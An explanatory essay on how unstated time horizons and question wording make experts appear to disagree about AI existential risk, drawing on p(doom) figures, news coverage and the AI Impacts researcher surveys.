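# Unstated time horizons as a source of disagreement about AI risk

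## What is a time horizon, and how can leaving it out create a disagreement?

Since 2023, researchers, company executives and politicians have argued about whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, which usually means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. They often don't state a time horizon, the period their claims cover. Suppose a reporter asks two engineers, "Is AI an existential danger?" One is thinking of the next ten years and says no. The other is thinking of the whole future and says yes. Both may expect the same small risk every year, indefinitely. That risk adds up to very little over ten years but a great deal over a thousand, so both answers are fair. Because the reporter didn't specify a period, the two answers get reported as a disagreement between experts.

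A claim's time horizon is the period it covers, such as "by 2100". (METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses the phrase in an unrelated sense, to mean the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human.) Researchers can use surveys that vary the date, and forecasts made for fixed years, to test how many disputes about AI risk would disappear once both sides stated their time horizons.

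### Cumulative probability and yearly risk

Cumulative probability is the chance that an event has happened by a given date. It cannot fall as the date moves later, because a catastrophe that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2100. Yearly risk, which statisticians call the hazard rate, is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before.

Yearly risks build up into a cumulative probability. If the yearly risk is a constant h, humanity gets through one year with probability 1 − h and through T years with probability (1 − h) multiplied by itself T times. For small h that product is very close to exp(−hT). The chance of a catastrophe within T years is what remains:

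P = 1 − exp(−hT)

Over short periods, the total risk is close to h times T. For example, a risk of 1% a year for five years comes to 4.9%, close to the 5% that hT gives. Over long periods, the total grows more slowly than hT because the catastrophe can happen only once, and the total never exceeds 100%. If the yearly risk changes over time, the sum of the yearly risks replaces hT.

Suppose Ana expects a risk of 2% a year for 20 years and none after that, perhaps because she thinks people will by then have either lost control of AI or learned how to keep control of it. Ben expects a risk of 0.1% a year indefinitely. Ana's yearly risks add up to 20 × 0.02 = 0.4, so her cumulative probability levels off at 1 − exp(−0.4), or 33%, while Ben's keeps rising.

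| Period | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 18% | 1% |
| 74 years (to 2100) | 33% | 7% |
| 400 years | 33% | 33% |
| 1,000 years | 33% | 63% |

Whether Ana or Ben is more worried depends on the period. Over ten years Ana's figure is 18 times Ben's, but over a thousand years Ben's is nearly twice Ana's. Leaving out the period can also hide a disagreement, as the row for 400 years shows. If Ana is thinking of the whole future and Ben of the next four centuries, both will say "about one in three", and a listener will conclude that they agree. Yet Ana has reason to want emergency measures for 20 years, while Ben has reason to want institutions that last for centuries.

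### Four kinds of dispute

If two people estimate the probability of the same outcome by the same dates, at least one near and one far, any remaining difference between their estimates helps show what they disagree about.

If the dispute is only verbal, the two engineers would write down the same numbers for each time horizon and have nothing left to argue about. If they share Ben's view, those numbers would be 1% over ten years and 63% over a thousand.

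People who disagree only about timing give different probabilities of catastrophe for early dates and similar ones for later dates. One reader of King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), an essay against quoting a single probability of AI catastrophe, proposed splitting that number into the chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work) and the chance of catastrophe if someone does. Suppose two people agree that the chance of catastrophe given AGI is 20% and that any catastrophe would follow within a few years, but one gives a 90% chance of AGI by 2040 and the other gives 10%. Multiplying the two chances, the first person gets an 18% chance of catastrophe by 2040 and the second gets 2%. If both think AGI is 95% likely by 2100, they both get 19% for that date.

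If two people disagree about whether the catastrophe will happen at all, their estimates differ at every date, however late. Suppose both people in the example instead give AGI a 90% chance by 2040 and a 95% chance by 2100, but one puts the danger at 20% once AGI exists and the other at 2%. Their estimates are again 18% and 2% for 2040, and they are 19% and 2% for 2100. Someone who heard only the 2040 figures could not tell this pair from the last one, so the test needs a distant date as well as a near one.

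The multiplication is this simple only if the danger comes soon after AGI. Another of King's readers pointed out that in older scenarios, where AI quickly goes from human level to overwhelming superiority, nearly all the risk comes in the first few years, and that people now worry about a much wider variety of threats. If some of those threats take decades to play out, catastrophe could come long after AGI, so people need to state both dates.

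In the last kind of dispute, two people agree on the probability of catastrophe at every date but disagree about what to do, because they differ on how much a distant harm should count now. Suppose both expect a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100, nearly all of it in the final years of the century. One counts a death in 2100 the same as a death today. The other discounts future harm by 3% a year, so a harm 74 years away counts for about 11% as much as the same harm now. The first will want to spend far more on prevention, and further evidence about AI won't resolve their disagreement. A commenter on *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* suspects, without offering data, that AI companies and the general public discount the future much more steeply than the online communities where worry about AI risk took shape, and that this explains a good part of the disagreement.

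People often fail to distinguish timing from discounting. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", defining AGI as AI better at STEM research than the best human scientists. Some 42% agreed. An expert might agree because they expect AGI to be a century away, or because they think even a harm 30 years away does not deserve attention today, and we can't tell from the percentage how many had each reason. On the five-point scale of agreement, academics averaged 3.18 and AI safety researchers 1.86. This gap is wide, though safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample. It could come from different expected dates for AGI, different weights on the future, or both.

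Real disputes can also mix these kinds. Ana and Ben disagree about how soon the danger comes and whether it ever ends, so stating dates helps them see what they are arguing about but does not settle the argument.

### p(doom), a probability without a date

The most quoted number in this debate is p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. The term began as shorthand in the online rationalist community and spread in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, collected a dozen such figures, from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to 0% for the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, and warned that many experts give no timeframe. Neither of these two figures has a date in the list, so strictly nobody can tell from them whether the two men disagree about whether a catastrophe will ever happen, though they appear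 to.

Estimates of AI risk also differ in the outcome they refer to. Grey and Segerie call a loss existential if it permanently prevents humanity from recovering its full potential, which includes extinction, permanent disempowerment and unremovable totalitarian rule. A commenter under King's essay gave an example of the confusion this can cause. One person says 90%, meaning that AI will probably take control from humans, while another says 5%, meaning that AI will probably not kill everyone. Both expect AI to take control and neither expects it to kill everyone, so they don't disagree about the facts. Stating a time horizon wouldn't clear up the confusion unless they also stated the outcome.

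News reports can change or omit the time horizon a speaker gave. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, backed him and put the risk at more than 10% "within the next decade". A third researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote of "the next few years". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes all three accurately, but its opening sentence says they warn that AI could destroy humans "this decade". Hubinger's ten years run to 2036. If his risk were exactly 10%, spread evenly over that period, only about 4% would fall before the end of 2030. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gives no time period. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher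 Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, kept the ten years and also reported that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low. He could therefore truthfully answer "no" when asked whether today's AI poses a serious risk and "yes" when asked about the next decade.

Reporters then set Hubinger's estimate, which has a time frame, beside estimates that have none. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says influential people have echoed his position for years. It cites a 10% to 20% chance of extinction from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and a risk "as high as 20%" from Elon Musk, but gives no time frame for either. These estimates match Hubinger's only if they also cover about ten years. If they cover a century, Hubinger is much more alarmed than Hinton or Musk.

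The same article includes a 25% chance from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He gave that number on stage in September 2025. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), an interviewer asked for his p(doom), and Amodei said he hated the term before putting 25% on things going "really, really badly" and 75% on their going "really, really well". He didn't specify a date or an event. The two numbers add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a mixed future, so they seem more like a rough division between good and bad futures than an estimate of extinction. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* defined "badly" as anything from threats to societal systems to existential risks, but that wording is the outlet's.

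Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in 2026, did specify what his estimate covered, but the list that Grey and Segerie compiled shows only "46%". *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces his full statement from 2023, which gives a 46% chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. By "powerful" he meant able to make human labour obsolete. The ten years start when that AI is built, so someone who expects it in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2080 could both accept his 46% and disagree completely about the risk by 2050. Christiano also gave separate figures for narrower outcomes, including 22% for an AI takeover and 20% for the death of most humans within those ten years. The 20% is the closest match to Hubinger's estimate, although Hubinger spoke of killing all humans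 rather than most.

Some people who give a p(doom) mean the chance that doom ever happens. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports a p(doom) of about 10% from the podcast host Lex Fridman, next to Musk's and Amodei's figures. King had noted earlier that Fridman apparently used the term for AI killing everyone at any point in the future. A claim can also give a date but leave the event unclear. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) gives a firm year for a warning from the researcher Nikola Jurkovic, but "risk to humanity" could mean extinction or something much milder, and the article's summary mentions human survival, critical infrastructure and livelihoods together.

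Leaving the date out of a risk estimate adds a large error, even if the estimate is already a guess. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Hinton as saying that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", and he may be right about the numbers. But if the yearly risk is constant, a 10% chance of catastrophe over ten years implies about 1.05% a year, while a 10% chance over a hundred years implies about 0.105%. By 2100, the higher rate gives a 54% chance of catastrophe and the lower one gives under 8%.

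## Do experts give different dates when the same question is put another way?

Two people with the same beliefs can give different dates, because the answer depends partly on how the question is asked. The clearest evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research organisation AI Impacts ran among machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2023 round, researchers put an even chance of machines outdoing humans at every task 17 years away when asked one way and 34 years away when asked another.

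### How the survey works

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, was published in a journal in 2025 and reports the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds. In October 2023 the team wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Of those contacted, 2,778 people (15%) replied.

The main timing question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The team told respondents to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

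A random half of the respondents got fixed-year questions, which ask for the probability of an event by a given year. For HLMI, the team asked about 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. The other half got fixed-probability questions, which ask when the probability will reach a given level, in this case 10%, 50% and 90%. Most of the other fixed-year questions used 50 years rather than 40. According to the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the HLMI question used 40 by mistake in an earlier round, and the team kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.

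Either form yields three points per person, each pairing a year with a probability. To combine the answers into one forecast, the team fits a smooth curve of cumulative probability, from the gamma family, to each person's three points, then takes the mean of everyone's probabilities for each future year. If three respondents' curves give probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10% by 2047, the combined forecast for that year is 50%, although only one of the three curves gives that probability. Giving both forms equal weight, the team arrived at a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

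The curve fitting distorts some people's answers. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two points exactly but usually not three. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, judged the fit extremely poor for more than 15% of the answers he examined. When he tried more flexible curves that pass through all three points, the combined forecast hardly changed.

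### Even odds in 20 years, or in 40

The gap between the two forms is already there in the raw answers, before anyone fits a curve. Adamczewski gives these medians for HLMI, counting from 2023:

| Form of question | Nearest point | Middle point | Farthest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probability | 10% within 5 years | 50% within 20 years | 90% within 50 years |
| Fixed-year | 10% within 10 years | 30% within 20 years | 50% within 40 years |

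The fixed-probability group gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years, while the fixed-year group gave 30%. The fixed-year group reached 50% only at 40 years. The team's own figures of 17 and 34 years come from averaged curves rather than medians, but the ratio is again two to one.

Because the team assigned the forms at random, the two groups should hold nearly the same views on average. About 1,700 people answered the HLMI question, and the same pattern appears across questions and survey rounds, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. A reporter might ask one researcher when HLMI will have an even chance of existing, and ask another how likely it is by 2063. If the first says 2043 and the second says 50%, the reporter will write that they disagree by 20 years, though each might have given the other's answer if asked the other's question. Both researchers stated their dates, but the apparent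 disagreement came from asking the question in two ways.

The gap also affects estimates of risk. Suppose, as in the earlier AGI example, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% once HLMI exists and that any catastrophe follows quickly. The medians imply a 10% risk within 20 years under one form of the question and 6% under the other.

Switching the form of the question moves the date by 17 years, which is more than some real differences between groups of researchers. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the combined 50% date moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else.

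People who answered the same form of the question still disagreed far more than that. In the fixed-probability group, 15% of respondents put the 50% date 7 years away or sooner, and another 15% put it 50 years away or later. In the fixed-year group, the middle 70% of answers for "within 20 years" ran from 4% to 75%. The question's form cannot explain these differences, because it was the same for everyone in each group. The respondents may not have known how far apart they were. The team also asked how much they disagreed with a typical researcher in the field about HLMI's timing, and 44% answered "not much" while only 10% answered "a lot".

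Adamczewski questions whether all of this is disagreement. If a different form of question would double a person's answer, that person may have no settled date in mind, and expert opinion might be better described as unstable than divided. Still, unsettled views alone can't easily explain a sevenfold spread among answers to a single form of the question, so some of the spread is probably real disagreement about timing.

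Grace and colleagues report that fixed-year questions produced later dates in 2016 and 2022 as well as in 2023. *Chance date bias*, a short AI Impacts note on the 2016 round, reports the same effect among workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, so it is not limited to people who study AI. The effect also appears in questions about single occupations. In 2023, the median answer to the fixed-year question gave a 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, but about 85% of the fixed-probability group put the 50% date at 2043 or earlier.

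### Every task, or every occupation

A change in what the question asks about moved the dates much further. The team asked 774 of the 2023 respondents about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. As with HLMI, respondents were to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. These are the years by which the combined forecasts reach 50%:

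| Survey round | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, or only slightly later. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know what causes it, but they suggest several possibilities.

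One possible explanation is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. People answering about occupations could therefore allow for delays from wars or collapses. This can't explain much of the gap unless respondents thought a major disruption was likely. In Adamczewski's recalculation of the published curves, the chance for tasks reaches 50% in 2047, while the chance for occupations is only 20% in 2051. For disruption alone to cut 50% to 20%, respondents would have to see about a 60% chance of a major disruption by mid-century.

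The questions that came before may matter more. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by jobs in the sciences and health care. Someone who has just thought about a job that seems especially hard to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has considered "every task" in the abstract.

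Respondents may also have read the two questions differently. From testing the questions, the team suspects that some people thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or took full automation to mean that employers had replaced their workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AI forecasts, makes the second mistake. It says the occupations estimate requires "economic deployment" as well as capability, although the question asked only about feasibility. If analysts writing about the survey misread the question this way, some respondents probably did too.

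The raw answers show that the two gaps differ in kind as well as size. For occupations, the two forms nearly agree at the low end, where the fixed-probability group put a 10% chance 40 years away and the fixed-year group gave a 10% chance at 50 years. Adamczewski also plotted everyone's probability that machines could do all occupations by 2080 or 2100, and the answers formed one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. He found no such split for tasks. Researchers may really fall into two camps about occupations, or the two clusters may come from two readings of the question.

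### How both sides can quote the same survey

Suppose a campaigner for AI regulation says that researchers see an even chance of machines beating humans at every task by 2040. Her opponent replies that researchers don't see an even chance of machines being able to do every job until 2116. Both have quoted the 2023 survey accurately, but their dates are 76 years apart because she used the fixed-probability answer about tasks and he used the combined answer about occupations.

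For the 20 years from 2023, the median estimate of the chance of HLMI was 50% in the fixed-probability form and 30% in the fixed-year form. The median estimate of the chance that machines could do all occupations was 2% in the fixed-year form. Anyone who describes all three figures as "the chance that AI can do everything humans do within 20 years" can use the same respondents' answers to support either alarm or complacency.

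Academic articles that quote only one of the dates seem to favour the earlier one. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for tasks or for occupations. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. Seven articles are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that many readers have seen the 2047 date for tasks and not the 2116 date for occupations. When Adamczewski pooled the two questions with equal weight and took medians, he got an even chance by 2073.

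### Why might naming the years produce later dates?

AI Impacts wrote of the effect in its note, "We have not seen this bias elsewhere." Psychologists and decision analysts had compared the two kinds of question before, though not for the dates of AI milestones. Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson, in *Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (1999), found that people are badly overconfident when they give a range for an unknown quantity, and much less so when they judge how probable a given statement about it is. Abbas and colleagues, in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (2008), found that answers were slightly but consistently more accurate when the questioner named the values and asked for probabilities. These studies had shown that the form of a question changes the answer, but a difference in overconfidence does not by itself predict that one form will produce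 later dates.

Overconfidence could explain part of the pattern. A researcher who has to name the years for 10%, 50% and 90% may start from a best guess and place the other two dates too close to it, which makes her probability curve too steep. But if she errs equally on both sides, her 50% date doesn't change, and in the survey the 50% date moved from 20 years to 40. Narrow ranges can't account for that unless something also makes the 50% date earlier.

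Rewording the question might change experts' dates partly because some experts confuse the most likely year for HLMI with the year by which it has a 50% chance of arriving. Many forecasts are lopsided, with a peak in the next couple of decades and a long tail of later dates. A researcher might think the 2030s the most likely decade for HLMI and still give it less than a 50% chance by 2040. If she answers the 50% question with her most likely year, her date will be too early. Questions that supply the year and ask for a probability do not prompt this mistake.

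Other explanations attribute the error to the fixed-year question. People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay near it, which psychologists call anchoring. A respondent who reads "10 years, 20 years, 40 years" may take those as the sensible range and spread her probability across it, even if she would have named 15 years unprompted. She may also write 50% for a distant year because she has no idea, and the analysis then counts that as a forecast of even odds.

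The fixed-probability form has a similar fault, because asking when the chance will reach 90% presumes that it will. Some respondents wrote "never", which the team recorded as 100 million years.

The survey cannot separate these causes, but researchers could do so by asking one random group about 5, 10 and 20 years and another about 20, 50 and 100. If anchoring is the cause, the second group should give a lower probability for 20 years. If both groups give the same probability for 20 years, the cause is more likely the fixed-probability form.

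### Which form came closer to the truth?

AI Impacts says it does not know which form of the question is more reliable, so it combines them. Events since 2023 seem to favour the earlier dates. The survey also asked about 39 narrower tasks, and the combined forecast put the last of them 27 years away. That task requires an AI to pick a famous open problem in mathematics from a list, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and solve it "without more input from humans". In November 2026, three years after the survey, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, which is a Millennium Prize problem. On a strict reading, whether this counts depends on how much the people involved contributed. The proof is also relevant to the forecast that AI was 22 years away from proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals.

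An arrival 24 years ahead of the 50% date is useful evidence against the later dates, but far from proof that they were wrong. If the yearly chance were constant, a forecast of even odds within 27 years would imply a chance of about 2.5% a year, or 7% over three years. Now suppose that the two forms of the question differed for this task as they did for HLMI, with 50% dates of 18 and 36 years. The chance of success within three years would be about 11% on the earlier forecast, which comes from the fixed-probability answers, and 6% on the later one. An early arrival therefore favours the fixed-probability answers by about two to one.

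Further milestones reached earlier than forecast are not independent evidence, because one advance in mathematical reasoning can bring several of them within reach at once. People also notice the forecasts that proved too late and forget the ones still pending. A fair score would cover all 39 tasks, including physical ones such as wiring a new house, which respondents put 17 years away. HLMI requires every task, so its date depends on the last one AI masters, not on mathematics.

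More general scoring of forecasts points the same way, with exceptions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected it to be slower. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts of 2025 results on benchmarks of AI research and development were mostly right. Neither compares the two forms of question. If experts expected everything to happen later than it did, the form that gave earlier dates would look more accurate, even if it recorded their beliefs less accurately.

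As a further check, the survey team asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, and projected that pace forward. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 17 years from the fixed-probability form. But each projection covers a single area, and HLMI requires success in all of them, so one would expect HLMI to take longer.

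All these dates record what researchers thought in October 2023, and other forecasters have since given much earlier ones. The 2026 review of AI forecasts puts the central estimates of prediction markets and of models based on computing power in the 2030s. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027. That is a narrower milestone than HLMI, so it does not directly contradict a date of 2047, but few people would use the 2023 survey as a guide to current expert opinion.

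The 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey could show whether the gap between the question forms has narrowed as the technology has come closer. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025) asked in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* for newer surveys, and Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, dated 31 October 2025, still listed them as "coming soon". The review of AI forecasts, written in early 2026, treated the 2023 round as the latest large survey of experts.

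## Does adding a deadline change the risk that experts report?

Adding a 100-year deadline made little or no difference to the risk that AI researchers reported in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Grace and colleagues asked two random groups for the probability that "future AI advances" will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but added "within the next 100 years" to the question for one group. Answers averaged 16.2% without the deadline and 14.4% with it, and the median was 5% in both groups.

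No expert saw both versions, and the wording was otherwise identical, so comparing the answers directly tests whether leaving out a date changes them. But the comparison covers only one deadline, which is far in the future.

### Is the gap more than noise?

Individual answers varied a great deal. Their standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the average, was 23 percentage points among the 1,321 people who saw no deadline and 22.2 points among the 655 who saw one. Dividing each standard deviation by the square root of the group's size gives the standard error of each average, 0.63 and 0.87 points. The standard error of the gap between the averages is then:

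√(0.63² + 0.87²) = 1.07 points

The gap of 1.8 points is about 1.7 times its standard error. If the deadline had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 9% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5% before they call a difference real.

The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.3 to 3.9 points. The deadline may have had no effect, but it is unlikely to have lowered the average by more than about four points, a quarter of the undated figure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.8 points, the survey would have needed about 2,450 people in each group, but it had only 2,778 respondents in total.

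The equal medians are weaker evidence than they look, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. If many of them say exactly 5%, the median can stay at 5% even when the answers above and below it change.

### Why might a century and all of time get the same answer?

Perhaps people who see no date assume a period of about a century. A researcher may read an unstated time limit into "future AI advances", just as someone who asks whether a house will flood means during the years they might live there. If the averages were one person's beliefs and the yearly risk were constant, a 14.4% risk over a century would grow to 16.2% after 114 years.

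Or people may think that the danger comes early or not at all, as Ana did in the earlier example. The survey's main forecast fits this view. It gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, and the 100-year window ends in 2123, so a catastrophe soon after HLMI would probably fall well inside the window. The forecast for when machines can do every occupation fits badly, because it reaches 50% only in 2116. If catastrophe required such machines, little more than half of the total risk would fall inside the window, and the dated answers should have averaged about 8% or 9%.

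It is also possible that people pay little attention to the deadline. They may base their estimate on how convincing they find the arguments for AI danger, and so give the same number for any deadline.

Only this last habit is a failure of judgement. Assuming a century is a reasonable way to read a vague question, and the belief that the danger will come early or never may well be right. But someone who ignores the period would give the same probability for ten years as for a hundred. Both answers can be right only if nearly all of the century's risk falls in the first ten years. Few respondents can have believed that, since their median probability of HLMI within ten years was only 10%.

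AI Impacts could find out which explanation is right by giving other random groups deadlines of 10, 30 and 1,000 years. The table shows roughly what each explanation predicts. Only the 14% figure for a century comes from the survey. The first row assumes a constant yearly risk, and the second assumes the risk is spread evenly over the next 50 years and then ends.

| If people... | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | No date |
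|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| assume a century when they see no date | 2% | 5% | 14% | 79% | 14% |
| expect the danger early or never | 3% | 9% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| ignore the period | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% |

The 10-year version would show whether people ignore the period. The 1,000-year version would separate people who assume a century from those who expect the danger early or never, and the 30-year version would show how early the second group expects it. The experiment could be small, because about 70 people per group would usually be enough to tell 14% from 3%. Each person should see only one deadline, because people who see several side by side will probably make their answers consistent.

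### Forecasters who ignored the deadline

Psychologists have run this kind of experiment on shorter periods. Daniel Kahneman had studied scope insensitivity, the tendency to give much the same answer when the quantity in a question changes. For example, people in one study valued saving 2,000 migratory birds about as highly as saving 200,000. Kahneman predicted that forecasters would treat time similarly, weighing the arguments for and against an event but forgetting how long it had to happen.

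Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, who ran a large forecasting project funded by the US intelligence community, tested the prediction with questions about Syria. They asked some forecasters how likely Bashar al-Assad's regime was to fall within three months, and asked others about six months. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that ordinary forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, gave 15% and 24%.

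Ordinary forecasters gave the regime a 40% chance of falling within three months. If the risk were constant, that would imply a 64% chance within six. Their answers instead imply that a regime that survived the first three months would have less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three, which is hard to justify in the middle of a civil war. At constant risk, the superforecasters' 15% over three months implies 28% over six, close to the 24% they gave.

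The Syrian case is extreme. In the other examples from *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015), ordinary forecasters did respond to scope, though less than they should have. The evidence therefore suggests that they tend to pay too little attention to time, not that they are generally unable to notice it.

*How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) lists sensitivity to scope, including time, among the skills that superforecasters acquired in forecasting tournaments. Thousands of people in those tournaments forecast events that soon happened or didn't, and only the top 2% each year became superforecasters. Nobody gets that kind of practice on human extinction. AI researchers may still be better than ordinary forecasters at accounting for time, because they work with probabilities,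 but Grace and colleagues say that, as far as they know, their respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting.

AI researchers clearly take time into account when asked about specific years. The fixed-year group gave higher probabilities of HLMI for later years. But each person in that group saw all three years together, which made the comparison hard to miss, whereas each person who answered the extinction question saw one deadline or none.

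### Answers that break the rules of probability

Two other questions in the 2023 survey suggest that researchers' extinction estimates depend partly on how a scenario sounds.

| Question | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment, no date | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment, no date | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
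| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 9.0% | 5% |

AI advances could cause extinction through loss of control or in other ways, such as deliberate misuse, so the risk from loss of control can't exceed the risk from AI advances in general. But researchers put it 3.2 points higher on average. That gap is 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance, and the 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction. Some people may have misread the question about loss of control as asking how likely extinction would be if humans could not control AI, which would justify a higher number.

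In a 2015 class that the online magazine Edge published, Tetlock connected this kind of error with the neglect of time. Ordinary forecasters had trouble separating Assad's chances over six months from his chances over twelve, and Tetlock compared this with a question about floods. One version describes a flood that kills at least 1,000 people somewhere in North America within 30 years. The other adds that an earthquake causes the flood by breaking a dam. The added detail makes the event less likely but the story better, and people are tempted to judge the story. "Human inability to control" AI may have the same effect as the dam, because it gives people a specific disaster to picture.

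The last question in the table sets no deadline and assumes HLMI will exist. Both should raise the risk, yet the average answer is lower than the one for extinction or disempowerment within a century. Respondents had to divide 100% among several outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, which may have led them to assign less to the worst. Some may also not count permanent disempowerment as "extremely bad", so this comparison is looser than the one about loss of control. Still, the form of the question may have moved the average by five points or more, which is more than the deadline is likely to have moved it.

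### What examples of rare events did to public estimates

Wording had a much larger effect in a survey of the public. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, described asking several hundred members of the public about extinction by 2100. Their median answers were 2% for extinction caused by AI and 5% for extinction from any cause. Both fell between the estimates of superforecasters and those of experts, so neither looked odd.

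His team then asked the same people again, this time giving them eight or ten examples of unlikely events with their true probabilities. The median for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to one in 30 million, and the median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, to one in 15 million. People also answered in odds instead of percentages this time, so the examples may not account for the whole change.

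The deadline was 2100 both times. If the yearly risk were constant, Karger's team would have had to shorten the period from nearly 80 years to about an hour to lower the estimate from 2% to one in 30 million by changing the deadline alone.

Karger thinks that people who give a small percentage often can't tell 2% from one in 300,000. If he's right, "2%" from a member of the public may mean little more than "unlikely". He doesn't conclude that the lower answers are correct, and that would be hard to check. If several events each have a one-in-a-billion chance, almost certainly none will happen, and a forecaster who said one in a million will look as accurate as one who said one in a billion.

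AI researchers' answers would probably not move nearly so far. Grace and colleagues suggest that expertise and quantitative training might protect their respondents from this effect, and note that those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers. The second point is weak evidence, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to think about it. But even a small fraction of the effect on the public would be far larger than the effect of the 100-year deadline. If examples only halved the researchers' undated average, it would fall by about eight points, more than four times the gap between the dated and undated answers.

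### Did the deadline bring researchers closer together?

The deadline could have a real effect even if the averages are similar. Some researchers who saw no date might have been thinking of the next ten years and given low numbers, while others were thinking of the next thousand years and gave high ones. A 100-year deadline would then raise the low answers and lower the high ones. The average might hardly change, but the answers would move closer together.

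Researchers disagreed about the risk of extinction about as much when the question gave them all the same century to consider as when they had to guess the period. The standard deviation of their answers was 23 points without the deadline and 22.2 with it. The interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the answers, was 19 points without it and 19.9 with it. This counts against the idea that missing dates cause much of the disagreement.

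The evidence is weaker if respondents ignored the deadline, because it then couldn't have cleared up a misunderstanding about the period. But in that case their percentages didn't refer to any definite period, so they were disagreeing about how threatening AI seems rather than thinking of different periods. To learn how much risk they expect by a given year, a survey team would have to make them think about time, for example by asking about several dates together.

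The result also does not justify comparing a forecast for the next decade with one that has no date, as Axios did with Hubinger's and Hinton's estimates. People who assume an undated question covers a century and people who expect the danger early or never could both answer 14% to that question but only 2% or 3% for the next ten years.

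## Do forecasters disagree less over longer periods?

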